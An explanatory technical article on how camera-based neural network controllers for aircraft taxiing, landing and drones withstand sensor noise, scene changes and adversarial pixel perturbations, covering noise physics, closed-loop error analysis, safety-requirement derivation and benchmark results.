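# How well neural networks that steer aircraft from camera images withstand sensor noise

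## What does a vision-based neural controller do, and what can disturb its camera?

A vision-based neural controller uses a neural network to turn camera images into steering commands, or into position estimates from which a conventional program computes the commands. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants engineers fit to thousands of example images. Research groups have put such controllers into experimental aircraft, drones and cars, often in simulators and sometimes in the real vehicle. Cameras are attractive because they are cheap and light and need no equipment on the ground. But an image depends on the lighting, the weather, the state of the pavement and the camera's electronics as well as the vehicle's position, so all of these can affect the steering.

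### From image to command

Take an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The camera takes a picture. Software crops and shrinks it, and the network computes two numbers from the pixels: the crosstrack error, which is the sideways distance from the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and that line. A short formula then converts the two numbers into a steering angle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use

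φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the crosstrack error in metres, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle, both in degrees. Engineers call this a proportional controller, because the correction grows in proportion to the error. An aircraft 2 m to one side of the line and pointing 5 degrees further away from it gets −1.48 − 2.2, or about −3.7 degrees, which turns it back. The aircraft moves, the next picture shows the runway from a slightly different place, and the calculation starts again. This cycle, in which each command changes the next image, is the closed loop.

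In the modular design just described, a perception network estimates where the vehicle is and a conventional controller steers. A direct (or "end-to-end") design uses one network to map pixels to commands, with no position estimate in between. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza, 2026) describes one built for a drone. The network receives the current camera image, a photograph taken from the place the drone should reach, and its own previous command. Fifty times a second, it outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. It gets no measurement of position, speed or attitude, so it has to infer motion from the sequence of images. On a real drone, in an indoor space not used in training, it reached the goal in 84% of 25 flights.

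"Direct" is a matter of degree, though. In that drone, a separate flight controller still turns the rotation rates into motor speeds. In *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), the network commands a racing drone's four motors itself, and the drone flies at up to 21 metres per second. But another network first reduces each picture to a black-and-white mask that marks the gates of the race course. The controlling network receives this mask instead of the raw image, along with gyroscope and motor-speed readings.

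In a modular design, one module's mistakes carry over into the modules that follow. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of self-driving designs, gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that classical drone software copes badly when estimation errors, delays and sensor noise compound, though the paper advocates direct policies and is partly arguing for its own approach. With a direct design, nobody can easily tell why the network issued a given command. Modular systems are easier to debug, and engineers can replace one part without touching the others, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out.

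That advantage helps anyone who studies noise. If the network outputs a distance in metres, a tester can compare it with the true distance, or substitute the true distance and see whether the failure goes away. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, made this substitution in a set of failed taxi runs. With true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met its requirement every time, so the fault lay in the perception network and not in the steering. A direct design has no intermediate estimate to check or replace. Verraest and colleagues provide something similar by training part of their network to output the drone's position and speed, which people can inspect.

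### The taxiing task and its two networks

Much of the research uses one task, in which an aircraft must follow the centreline of a runway using only a camera on its wing. The images usually come from X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator that renders the scene and computes how the aircraft moves. Researchers have built two quite different networks for this task, and papers sometimes call both "TaxiNet", so their results are easy to mix up.

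Boeing developed the original TaxiNet as an experimental system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a network of 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and three densely connected layers. The network outputs crosstrack error and heading error, and a separate hand-coded controller steers the aircraft. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial taxiing network with the same layout that reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has more than two million adjustable parameters.

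Studies of Boeing's system define success differently, so a statement that it "failed" or "stayed safe" means little without the limit that applied. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline in the study by Fremont and colleagues. Păsăreanu and colleagues used looser limits, also from their industrial partner, of 8 m to either side and 35 degrees of heading. Beyond these limits, the aircraft has left the taxiway or become hard to manoeuvre.

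In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) of Stanford designed a far smaller network so that it could be analysed mathematically. A simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport at 5 metres per second, and its camera takes one image per second. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resizes the remainder to 128 by 256 pixels and converts it to grey. It then divides the image into boxes of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which keeps the painted markings visible. Finally, it shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The network receives a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers.

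The network that takes those numbers as input has three hidden layers and only 32 nonlinear units. It estimates the crosstrack position d and the heading angle θ, and the rudder command is 0.015d + 0.008θ. Since the network's last layer and this formula are both linear, Julian and colleagues combined them into a single layer, turning the modular design into one network that maps pixels directly to a rudder command. In 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud, with no added disturbance, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds and never more than about 1 m away.

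The Stanford version has become a common benchmark. *SAVER* (2024), a software toolbox for testing networks by random sampling, uses it under the name TaxiNet, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still includes the taxiing task as one of its two test cases. The Stanford network's small size makes it easier to analyse mathematically, but results for a network with 128 grey input values and 32 units may not carry over to one that has millions of constants and takes colour images.

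### Landing

Landing is the other main task. Some airliners already land themselves, but only with an instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio antennas beside the runway whose signals show how far the aircraft is from the correct path. Cameras are of interest because many airports lack this equipment. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an account from an Airbus research unit, reports that Airbus aircraft use nearly 4,000 airports. Fewer than 1,000 of them have any ILS, and fewer than 100 have the most precise category, which automatic landing requires.

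*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the three stages of a typical camera system. A network finds the runway and crops the image to it. A network then locates features such as the runway's four corners, and a geometric calculation finds the aircraft's position. This calculation works because the corners' positions on the ground are known from surveys, and only certain camera positions would make the corners appear where they do in the image. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes such a system that doesn't need an instrument landing system or directly use satellite navigation. Acubed's network instead estimated the distance and the two angular deviations from the approach path without a separate geometric calculation. An error of 0.1 degrees in its vertical angle was large, because the usable range is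 only 0.7 degrees either way.

The geometry leaves little room for error at long range. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that from several kilometres away the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and that corner errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. A rough calculation shows why. Apparent width shrinks in proportion to distance, so if a runway that is really ten pixels wide measures nine, it appears about 11% further away. At 3 km that is some 330 m from a single pixel. (The real calculation uses all four corners, not the width alone.)

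A different problem arises close to the runway, where the two near corners drop out of the bottom of the image. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) address this by training a network to find the runway's lines as well as its corners, because part of an edge often stays in view after its end has gone. In their training set of 6,730 real approach images, an average of 3.4 of the 4 corners and 4.7 of the 5 lines were visible. The left edge, right edge and centreline are not enough on their own to determine the aircraft's position. They are parallel on the ground, so an aircraft could move forward along the runway without changing where any of them falls in the image, and some other feature has to supply the distance. The study measured how accurately the network located the lines in the image and left the effect on the aircraft's estimated position for later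 work.

According to the survey in *LARD 2.0* (2026), developers have tried some landing pipelines in flight. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed guidance for machine-learning systems.

### Where camera noise comes from

A camera sensor is a grid of pixels that collect light. During the exposure, photons strike a pixel and release electrons in the silicon. Circuits convert the collected charge to a voltage, amplify it and round it to a whole number. Each step introduces errors.

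The most basic one comes from light itself. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of an unchanging scene give slightly different counts. This is shot noise. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and EMVA (2021), the camera-testing standard of the European Machine Vision Association, treats this as a law of physics common to all cameras. Read noise is the error that the sensor's circuits add when they convert and amplify the charge, and it does not depend on how much light there was. Independent errors add by their variances, so

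σ² = N + r²

where N is the average number of electrons that the light released, r is the read noise in electrons and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel's total noise. The noise as a share of the signal is σ/N.

Suppose the read noise is 5 electrons. In good light, a pixel might collect 10,000 electrons. The variance is then 10,000 + 25, so the standard deviation is about 100, or 1% of the signal. In dim light, the same pixel might collect 100 electrons. The variance is then 100 + 25, so the standard deviation is about 11.2, or 11% of the signal. Even a sensor with no read noise would only reduce this to 10%. Read noise exceeds shot noise only below 25 electrons, so for most of the range the way to reduce relative noise is more light or a longer exposure.

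The formula leaves out some smaller terms. Rounding to whole numbers adds a variance of one twelfth of a squared step. Heat also releases electrons, even in darkness. *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (Konnik and Welsh, 2014) reports that this dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. EMVA, however, dropped such rules from its standard because many modern sensors no longer follow them.

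A larger omission is fixed-pattern noise, the differences between pixels that stay the same from frame to frame. Some pixels are more sensitive than their neighbours, typically by 1 to 2% according to Konnik and Welsh. At 10,000 electrons that amounts to 100 to 200 electrons, as much as the shot noise or more. At 100 electrons it is only one or two, which is small next to the 11 electrons of other noise. The fixed pattern therefore matters most in bright daylight. Averaging several frames reduces shot noise and read noise because they vary between frames, but it leaves the fixed pattern unchanged. Because the pattern doesn't vary, EMVA objects to calling it "noise" and prefers "nonuniformity".

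Fixed patterns are often stripes, because pixels in the same column share an amplifier. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) reports that people notice striped noise four to five times as easily as noise that differs pixel by pixel. Networks may not share this sensitivity, but there is some reason for concern because networks for taxiing and landing measure straight lines. Recent noise models explicitly include stripes. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) adds up shot noise, read noise, rounding and a "banding" term for stripes from uneven readout.

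Dead pixels are an extreme case, stuck at black or white or far from their neighbours. EMVA sets no universal threshold for calling a pixel defective, because applications differ in what they tolerate. Stanford's shrinking step illustrates the point. It averages only the 16 brightest pixels in each box of 256, so a pixel stuck at black usually drops out and does no harm. A pixel stuck at white always gets in, and can raise the box's value by up to about one sixteenth of the full scale. (Roughly so, because the earlier resizing blends neighbouring pixels.)

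Other faults come from motion and from the handling of the image after capture:

- Motion blur arises because the vehicle moves while the shutter is open. In a 10-millisecond exposure the taxiing Cessna moves 5 cm, and a drone at 21 metres per second moves 21 cm. Blur and shot noise pull against each other, since a longer exposure collects more light and smears the picture more.
- A rolling shutter reads the rows of the image one after another instead of all at once. If the aircraft turns at 10 degrees per second and the readout takes 20 milliseconds, the bottom row shows a direction 0.2 degrees different from the top row, and a straight edge leans. This need not be disabling. Verraest and colleagues mention a drone that won a race at champion level with a cheap rolling-shutter camera as its only means of perception.
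- Lossy compression discards fine detail and can leave visible block edges, which are again straight lines.
- Dropped frames leave the controller with an old picture, or none.

A dropped frame can disrupt flight even when the remaining images are sound. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how this happened to Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars. Its navigation used no neural network. It tracked its motion with inertial sensors and corrected the drift with a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software read the time stamp, predicted where familiar rocks and ripples should appear at that moment, and treated any mismatch as an error in its estimate of the helicopter's motion. About 54 seconds into the sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, a glitch dropped one image and put wrong time stamps on all later ones. The software then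 compared each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected for errors that did not exist. The helicopter rocked back and forth by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked, but it landed within about 5 m of its target. NASA credits the safe landing to generous stability margins and an earlier decision to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent. A test that examined the pictures one at a time would have missed the fault, because it was in the time stamps.

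### Three kinds of disturbance

An image disturbance is any change to the image that the vehicle's position does not explain. Sensor noise is a disturbance that arises in the camera. Environmental variation is a change in the scene itself, such as low sun, rain, a shadow or worn paint. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen by a person or an algorithm to alter the network's output as much as possible. These kinds can overlap. Dusk is environmental, but it can also reduce a pixel's signal from 10,000 electrons to 100, which raises the sensor noise from 1% to 11% of the signal. The distinction still matters because a test that suits one kind can be almost useless for another.

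Sensor noise is random, and engineers can measure its distribution, so they can test a controller by adding the right kind of noise, running the system many times and counting the results. In simulation it is easy to forget to add the noise, since rendered images contain no shot noise or read noise of their own. *SAVER* added random noise to every pixel of the shrunken taxi image and tested whether an aircraft that started 5 m off the line would be within 1 m of it after 100 m of taxiing. The measured distribution of final positions had to lie within 0.1 of the true one, with at most a 0.001 chance of error. A standard inequality gives the number of runs this requires as ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.1²), which rounds up to 381. The likelihood of meeting the 1 m target fell short of 90%. The number of runs does not depend on the number of pixels, so the method is attractive for large images. The result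 does depend on the noise model, however, and independent noise in each pixel is a simplification. EMVA makes the same assumption for raw sensor data and warns that it fails once a camera has reconstructed colours, removed noise or sharpened edges, as many cameras do before they output an image.

Environmental variation is large and correlated across pixels. A shadow darkens a whole region at once, stays there for many frames and can have an edge as sharp as a painted line. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the underlying problem: engineers train the network on a finite set of images, but it encounters a much wider variety in operation. Adding random noise to the training images does not produce that variety, so the appropriate test is to change the scene and render it again. Fremont and colleagues did this in a simulator, varying six parameters that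 covered the aircraft's starting position and orientation, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding adversarial perturbations. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network's output is the sum of its 128 pixel values, and that each pixel may change by at most δ, the pixel bound. If every pixel changes by δ with a random sign, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 11δ (√128 times δ). If all the changes have the same sign, the output moves by 128δ. There are 2^128 ways to choose the signs, so no feasible number of random trials will find the worst one. Finding it takes an optimisation method or a verifier, which is software that proves a stated property of a network or returns an input that violates it.

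Researchers disagree about how much adversarial disturbances matter for an aircraft. Julian and colleagues motivate their search for harmful pixel changes by pointing to skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots on real taxiways. Fremont and colleagues answer, in effect, that a mid-afternoon shadow will certainly occur one day, but a finely tuned pattern of pixel errors probably will not. Katz and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that image noise does not capture lighting or skid marks. Fremont's position seems to better describe what a pilot will meet. But a proof that covers every pixel change up to δ also covers any sensor noise that stays within δ, even if the noise's distribution is unknown, and sampling cannot provide that guarantee. The proof does not cover a shadow that changes pixels by more than δ.

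## How does an error in one image change the aircraft's path?

A proof or test on a single image bounds the error in one steering command. But an aircraft leaves the runway only after many commands, and each one changes the next camera image. Julian and colleagues make this point about local robustness, the property that no image change within a given bound moves the network's output by more than a given amount. An engineer cannot determine what level of disturbance is safe from local robustness alone. Average accuracy has a similar weakness. *On Offline Evaluation* (Codevilla, 2018) found that two driving networks with identical prediction error on recorded images can differ dramatically in how well they drive. The taxiing aircraft is simple enough that a few lines of arithmetic can show why.

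### The taxiing model

In the 2021 model by Katz and colleagues, two numbers describe the aircraft: the crosstrack error p and the heading error θ. Over a short time Δt they change as follows:

change in p = v·Δt·sin θ

change in θ = (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

Here v is the taxi speed (5 m/s), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and φ is the steering angle. As before, the controller computes φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ using the network's estimates of p and θ.

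These gains fit only metres and degrees. With them, an aircraft 2 m off the line steers by about 1.5 degrees. If the result were in radians, it would steer by 1.48 radians, or 85 degrees, which is absurd. In the published code, *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, Katz, Corso and Strong also list the network's training labels as crosstrack error in metres and heading error in degrees. Some restatements, including *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the heading in radians, which has to be converted to degrees before applying the gains.

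For small angles the sine and tangent are nearly proportional to the angle, so the model becomes linear. One degree of heading error carries the aircraft sideways at 5 × π/180, or 0.087 metres per second. Since v/L is 1, one degree of steering turns the aircraft by one degree per second. Combining the two gives

sideways acceleration = −0.44 × (sideways speed) − 0.065 × (p + e)

where e is the error in the estimated position, in metres. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with a damper. The 0.065 term pulls the aircraft towards the place where the network reports zero, and the 0.44 term slows it down as it gets there. Without the damper, the aircraft would swing from side to side about every 25 seconds.

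Suppose one image gives a position 1 m too far to the right and all the others are perfect. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes a controller that runs once a second in this model, so the wrong command lasts one second and turns the aircraft by 0.74 degrees. The aircraft drifts left while the controller uses the following images to correct the heading. It is furthest from the line about four seconds later, at only 11 cm.

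### Lasting errors and independent errors

A constant error keeps the aircraft to one side of the line, because the aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero. With a position error of 1 m in every image, it settles 1 m from the line. With a constant heading error of 1 degree, it settles where 0.74p = 0.44, about 0.6 m from the line. A camera mounted one degree askew would cause this heading error unless calibration corrected it.

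Changing the gains cannot remove the 1 m offset, because the controller has no other information about where the line is. Engineers can reduce the offset from a heading error by lowering the heading gain relative to the position gain, but doing so also reduces the damping.

At the other extreme, each image could bring a fresh random error, unrelated to the one before. If the errors have a standard deviation σ and a new one arrives every T seconds, the linear model gives the standard deviation of the path as approximately

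σ × √(0.065·T / (2 × 0.44))

For σ = 1 m and ten images a second, the scatter is about 0.09 m. The errors push the aircraft left and right in quick succession, and it turns too slowly to follow them. The scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images per second, so four times as many images halve it.

Most real errors probably lie between these extremes. The table compares position errors of the same typical size, 1 m, in the same linear model.

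| How the 1 m error behaves | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 m |
| Drifts, with correlation falling to 37% in 5 seconds | 0.70 m |
| Drifts, with correlation falling to 37% in 1 second | 0.37 m |
| Independent, one image a second | 0.28 m |
| Independent, ten images a second | 0.09 m |

A test that compared single images with the truth would give all five errors the same score, yet the largest effect on the path is more than ten times the smallest. Lasting or correlated errors therefore affect the path far more than independent ones. Shot noise and read noise change with every frame, whereas a shadow can stay in view for ten seconds and a sensor's fixed-pattern noise is always present.

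Random pixel noise may still cause harm. The network is not linear, so pixel noise that averages to zero need not produce position errors that average to zero. If noise hides a faint edge line in every frame, the network may make the same mistake each time, turning independent pixel noise into a lasting position error. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a study of robot arms, used mostly independent Gaussian noise but acknowledges that real perception errors depend on viewpoint, on what blocks the view and on the object's pose. Large errors can also be more common than a Gaussian distribution would predict.

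Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, tested how far an improvement in position estimates on recorded runs carries over to a robot's path. Their simulated wheeled robot followed a figure-of-eight path using wheel sensors and occasional sightings of known landmarks, with no camera. They compared six ways of estimating its position, first on the recorded runs and then with the estimate steering the robot.

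One neural network added corrections to an estimate based on wheel sensors alone, cutting the position error on recorded runs from 1.50 m to 0.28 m. When the corrected estimate was used to steer the robot, the crosstrack error fell only from 1.05 m to 0.69 m. Ranking the estimators by their accuracy on recordings still gave nearly the right order across 24 sensing conditions, and put the wrong estimator first in only five. But those recordings were continuous runs with the sensor's normal timing. When the test withheld landmark sightings for two seconds at a time, ranking by accuracy put the wrong estimator first in 18 of the 24 conditions.

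### Delay and weak damping

With the gains above, the taxiing loop never amplifies a position error. An error that oscillates between +1 m and −1 m moves the aircraft less than 1 m either way at any frequency, and about 0.6 m at the loop's natural period of 25 seconds. If the heading gain were 0.10 instead of 0.44, the loop would have less damping, and the same error with a period of about 26 seconds would build up a swing of 2.6 m either way. The scatter from independent noise at ten images a second would also double, to 0.18 m.

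Delay has a similar effect, because a late correction can push the aircraft further in the direction it is already moving. If the steering updates continuously but uses images 2.5 seconds old, an oscillating 1 m error with a period of about 13 seconds moves the aircraft by more than 3 m. With a delay of more than 2.7 seconds, the control loop is unstable, and even a tiny error causes growing swings. Few cameras are that slow, but other parts of the system can add delay. Holding each command for a second adds half a second on average. Averaging the estimates from the last four seconds, a natural way to reduce random noise, adds about two more.

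In this model, stability depends on how far the aircraft travels before it reacts, so a faster aircraft tolerates less delay. At 10 m/s, the loop becomes unstable when the delay reaches about 1.4 seconds, and a racing drone has even less time to react. In simulation, Julian and colleagues found disturbances that made the aircraft swing across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

### Errors that depend on where the vehicle is

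The discussion so far has treated the error as independent of the aircraft's position, but a network's error usually depends on the image, and therefore on where the aircraft is. Suppose the network reports only half the true distance from the line. The controller then steers back half as strongly, and a constant error that would have left the aircraft 1 m from the line leaves it 2 m away. If the network reports zero wherever the aircraft is, the controller doesn't steer it back at all. If the network puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, the controller steers it further out, where the error is larger still.

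An error in the heading estimate can cause the same failure even when the position estimate is perfect. The two terms in the steering formula cancel if, for every metre the aircraft is off the line, the network's heading estimate is wrong by a further 1.7 degrees towards the line. The controller then acts as if the aircraft were already returning.

A network can have a low average error and still be unable to steer. On images from the places where the undisturbed runs by Julian and colleagues ended, a network that always outputs zero would have an average error of only 0.29 m. Test images therefore have to include large offsets. The taxiing dataset gets them from runs in which the aircraft weaves from side to side down the whole runway.

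The risk also depends on where the aircraft is along the runway. Julian and colleagues found their network easier to fool in the gaps between the centreline's painted dashes, so an aircraft is at more risk when it crosses the line at a gap than at a dash.

### From perception error to path error

Control theory has long been able to turn a limit on sensor error into a limit on path error. The usual methods assume that the sensor's error is equally bounded everywhere, and a trained network offers no such assurance away from its training data. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, deal with this by combining two inequalities. The first describes the network:

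e ≤ R + S·d

Here e is the size of the perception error, d is the distance from the nearest state in the training data, R is the largest error on the training data itself and S is the most that the error can grow per unit of distance. The second inequality describes the vehicle and its controller:

d ≤ d₀ + G·e

The distance d₀ is how far the vehicle would stray from the training data if its perception were perfect. G is the loop's worst-case gain, meaning the largest deviation that perception errors of size 1 can cause, however they vary over time.

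Each inequality contains the quantity that the other one limits, which looks circular: the error is small if the vehicle stays close, and the vehicle stays close if the error is small. Substituting the first into the second breaks the circle:

d ≤ (d₀ + G·R) / (1 − G·S)

This holds as long as G·S is below 1 and the resulting distance lies within the region where S is valid. The method was not written for the taxiing model, but applying it to sideways position alone gives a simple example. The worst-case gain G is about 1.01, hardly more than the gain for a constant error, because the loop is well damped. With the heading gain at 0.10, it would be 3.3. Suppose the training data lie on the centreline, the network errs by at most 0.5 m there, and the aircraft starts on the line. If the error grows by 0.5 m per metre from the line, the aircraft stays within 1.02 m. If it grows by 0.9 m per metre,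 the limit is about 5.5 m, and at 1 m per metre the method gives no limit because G·S exceeds 1.

Dean and colleagues prove that, for one class of systems, the worst-case condition G·S < 1 is no stricter than it needs to be. Once G·S reaches 1, there is an error function with slope S that stops the vehicle from settling at its target. The condition is also nearly exact in the taxiing example. The guarantee ends at a slope of 0.99, and a network that always reports a distance of zero has an error slope of 1 and leaves the aircraft where it is.

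In the experiments, a simulated vehicle had to follow a fixed route using 800 by 600 pixel images from CARLA, a driving simulator. A small convolutional network, trained on about 30,000 images from around the route, estimated the vehicle's position. Two standard controllers, one designed for Gaussian errors and one for errors with a fixed bound, drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception failed. Controllers designed to satisfy the condition on G kept it close to that data. However, a control loop that reacts less to perception errors also follows a changing route less closely.

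The guarantee assumes that the vehicle's motion is linear and known, that the planned route stays near the training data, and that S is a true upper limit. The CARLA test met the first condition by moving the camera according to a simple linear model, which a real car would not follow. The method estimates S by sampling densely around each training point. With 100 steps along each axis, that takes 10,000 samples for two variables and a trillion for the six that describe an aircraft's position and orientation.

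The analysis also assumes that position alone determines the image. For a camera on a runway, this looks like the weakest of the assumptions, because light and weather can change the error without the aircraft moving. Dean and colleagues expect their results to extend to image noise that has only a bounded effect on the estimate, but values of R and S measured at noon may be wrong at dusk. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes their guarantees as covering "simple perception noises", which seems fair.

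### From a safety requirement to the accuracy a network needs

A developer usually starts with a limit on the path and has to work out how accurate the network must be. In the taxiing model, if the position and heading errors are constant and in the same direction, Boeing's limit of 1.5 m from the centreline requires the position error in metres plus 0.6 times the heading error in degrees to stay below 1.5. A position error of 1 m therefore leaves room for a little over 0.8 degrees of heading error. If the position error also grows by half a metre for each metre the aircraft is off the line, the inequality above allows a position error of only about 0.74 m on the line itself, even with a perfect heading estimate.

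Few systems are this simple, and *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) replaces the algebra with simulation. The developer first chooses an acceptable probability of failure and a few parameters that describe the perception system, such as the standard deviation of its errors. A simulator then runs the whole loop many times for each combination of parameter values. The combinations for which the system fails rarely enough form the safe set, and a network meets the requirement if its measured performance falls inside that set.

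The first example is a pendulum that a motor keeps upright using a camera. A run fails if the pendulum tips 45 degrees from vertical, and at most 10% of runs may fail. The runs vary the standard deviations of the errors in angle and in rate of turn. Testing 21 values of each, with 10,000 runs per combination, takes 4.41 million runs.

Katz and colleagues developed an algorithm that needs far fewer runs. It counts each combination's successes and failures and shares part of that count with similar combinations, since a slightly noisier sensor should be only slightly more dangerous. The algorithm learns from the results how widely to share, and shares less where the failure rate changes quickly. It uses new runs to test combinations that look safe or are still uncertain, and adds a combination to the safe set once the results show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is acceptable. After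 500 runs, it had found most of the pendulum's safe set.

The second example, which is closer to aviation, is a camera system that detects other aircraft and chooses a manoeuvre to avoid them. Three parameters describe its perception system: the field of view and two values that set how the chance of detection falls with distance. The acceptable probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.3 per simulated encounter, a limit meant for demonstration rather than for a real aircraft. Stricter limits require many more simulation runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure for each combination of parameter values, if no results are shared between combinations.

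The results depend on a simulator that the developer trusts and on which numbers describe the perception system. For the pendulum, the errors were independent from one step to the next and averaged zero. The taxiing model shows how much these assumptions can matter. Suppose a developer wants the aircraft's path to have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so that 1.5 m is three standard deviations. With independent errors at ten images a second, the network's error could have a standard deviation of 5.8 m and still meet this target. A network with a constant error of 5.8 m would have the same root-mean-square error but would put the aircraft 5.8 m from the centreline. A usable requirement therefore has to limit the lasting part of the error separately or state how long errors may persist. Detection has the same problem, because a probability that depends only on distance doesn't specify whether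 misses occur singly or many in a row.

Another approach trains the network with its effect on the vehicle in mind, penalizing a harmful mistake more heavily than a harmless one of the same size. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) did this for aircraft detection and reports a 37% increase in safety over a baseline in simulation. The method assumes that the perception system does not combine images over time, which excludes many practical designs. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) instead turned written safety rules into scores and adjusted the network to raise them. The resulting network also did better than conventionally trained ones in simulation. Neither method guarantees safety, and the 2022 study recommends further testing before deployment.

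## How much noise do these networks tolerate, and can training raise the limit?

Tolerance to noise depends on where in the system the noise enters. In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026) tested four controllers for a simulated drone that has to keep a target in the middle of its camera image and at a set distance. Software finds the target in the image and passes on only three numbers: its horizontal and vertical offsets from the centre, and its relative depth. Nine more numbers describe the drone's own motion (its velocity, its rotation rates and the direction of gravity). Two of the controllers were neural networks that learned by trial and error, one with progressively harder targets. The other two were classical formulas with gains tuned on stationary targets. None of the four was trained or tuned with noise.

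| Controller | Reward without noise | Reward lost to visual noise | Implied reward with noise | Episodes survived with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, direct training | 89.4 | 27.1% | 65 | 97.3% |
| Learned, gradually harder targets | 87.4 | 25.4% | 65 | 97.2% |
| Classical, centring only | 99.4 | 36.6% | 63 | 86.7% |
| Classical, centring and distance | 102.1 | 39.1% | 62 | 85.1% |

The reward combines how well the drone centres the target, keeps its distance and flies steadily. An episode counts as survived if the drone is still flying when time runs out. The implied reward is accurate only if the percentage losses were measured from the scores in the first column, which come from the stationary-target test.

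The noise level of 0.2 was the standard deviation of a random error in each of the three target numbers; no noise was added to the pixels. The horizontal offset is a fraction of the image width, so an error of 0.2 misplaces the target by a fifth of the picture, or 128 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide. This is a severe test of the controller, since a detector with errors that large has nearly lost its target, but it doesn't show how much pixel noise would cause such an error. For pixel noise, *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of a driving model, labels a standard deviation of 10 as typical of a camera sensor, 50 as heavy and 70 as severe. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel noise of 0.2 would be 51, about the level that study labels heavy, so the same figure means different things for pixels and for target numbers.

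The learned controllers did clearly better in percentage terms, but they also started lower, and with noise all four controllers ended up within about three points of each other. The difference in survival is more convincing. Part of it may arise because the classical formulas estimate the target's speed by subtracting the previous offset from the current one. If the two offsets have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.28, and dividing by the short time between images magnifies it. The networks receive only the current offsets. A classical controller that smoothed its speed estimate might have crashed less often.

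Survival also depends mostly on the motion sensors. When Jamwal and Chebrolu trained a network without image information, the drone survived every episode, though it barely followed the target and the reward was only 58. Without the motion measurements, it survived only 4.4% of episodes. Measured roughly against the reward of 58, visual noise removed about three-quarters of the camera's contribution to the directly trained network's reward, but the drone stayed in the air.

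### Single images and whole drives

Early robustness tests used single images. ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark, measures how well image classifiers handle noise, blur and other corruptions, and DeepTest (2018) altered images of road scenes and checked networks' steering angles. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collected such disturbances and applied them while a simulated car was driving. A network steered and set the speed on ten roads at each of five strengths, for a total of 50 drives per disturbance. The greatest strength was the highest at which a person could still make out the scene. Without disturbances, the car completed every road in both simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

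| Disturbance | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
| Poisson noise | 100% | 98% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 96% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 98% |
| Defocus blur | 96% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 94% |
| Brightness change | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast change | 90% | 52% |

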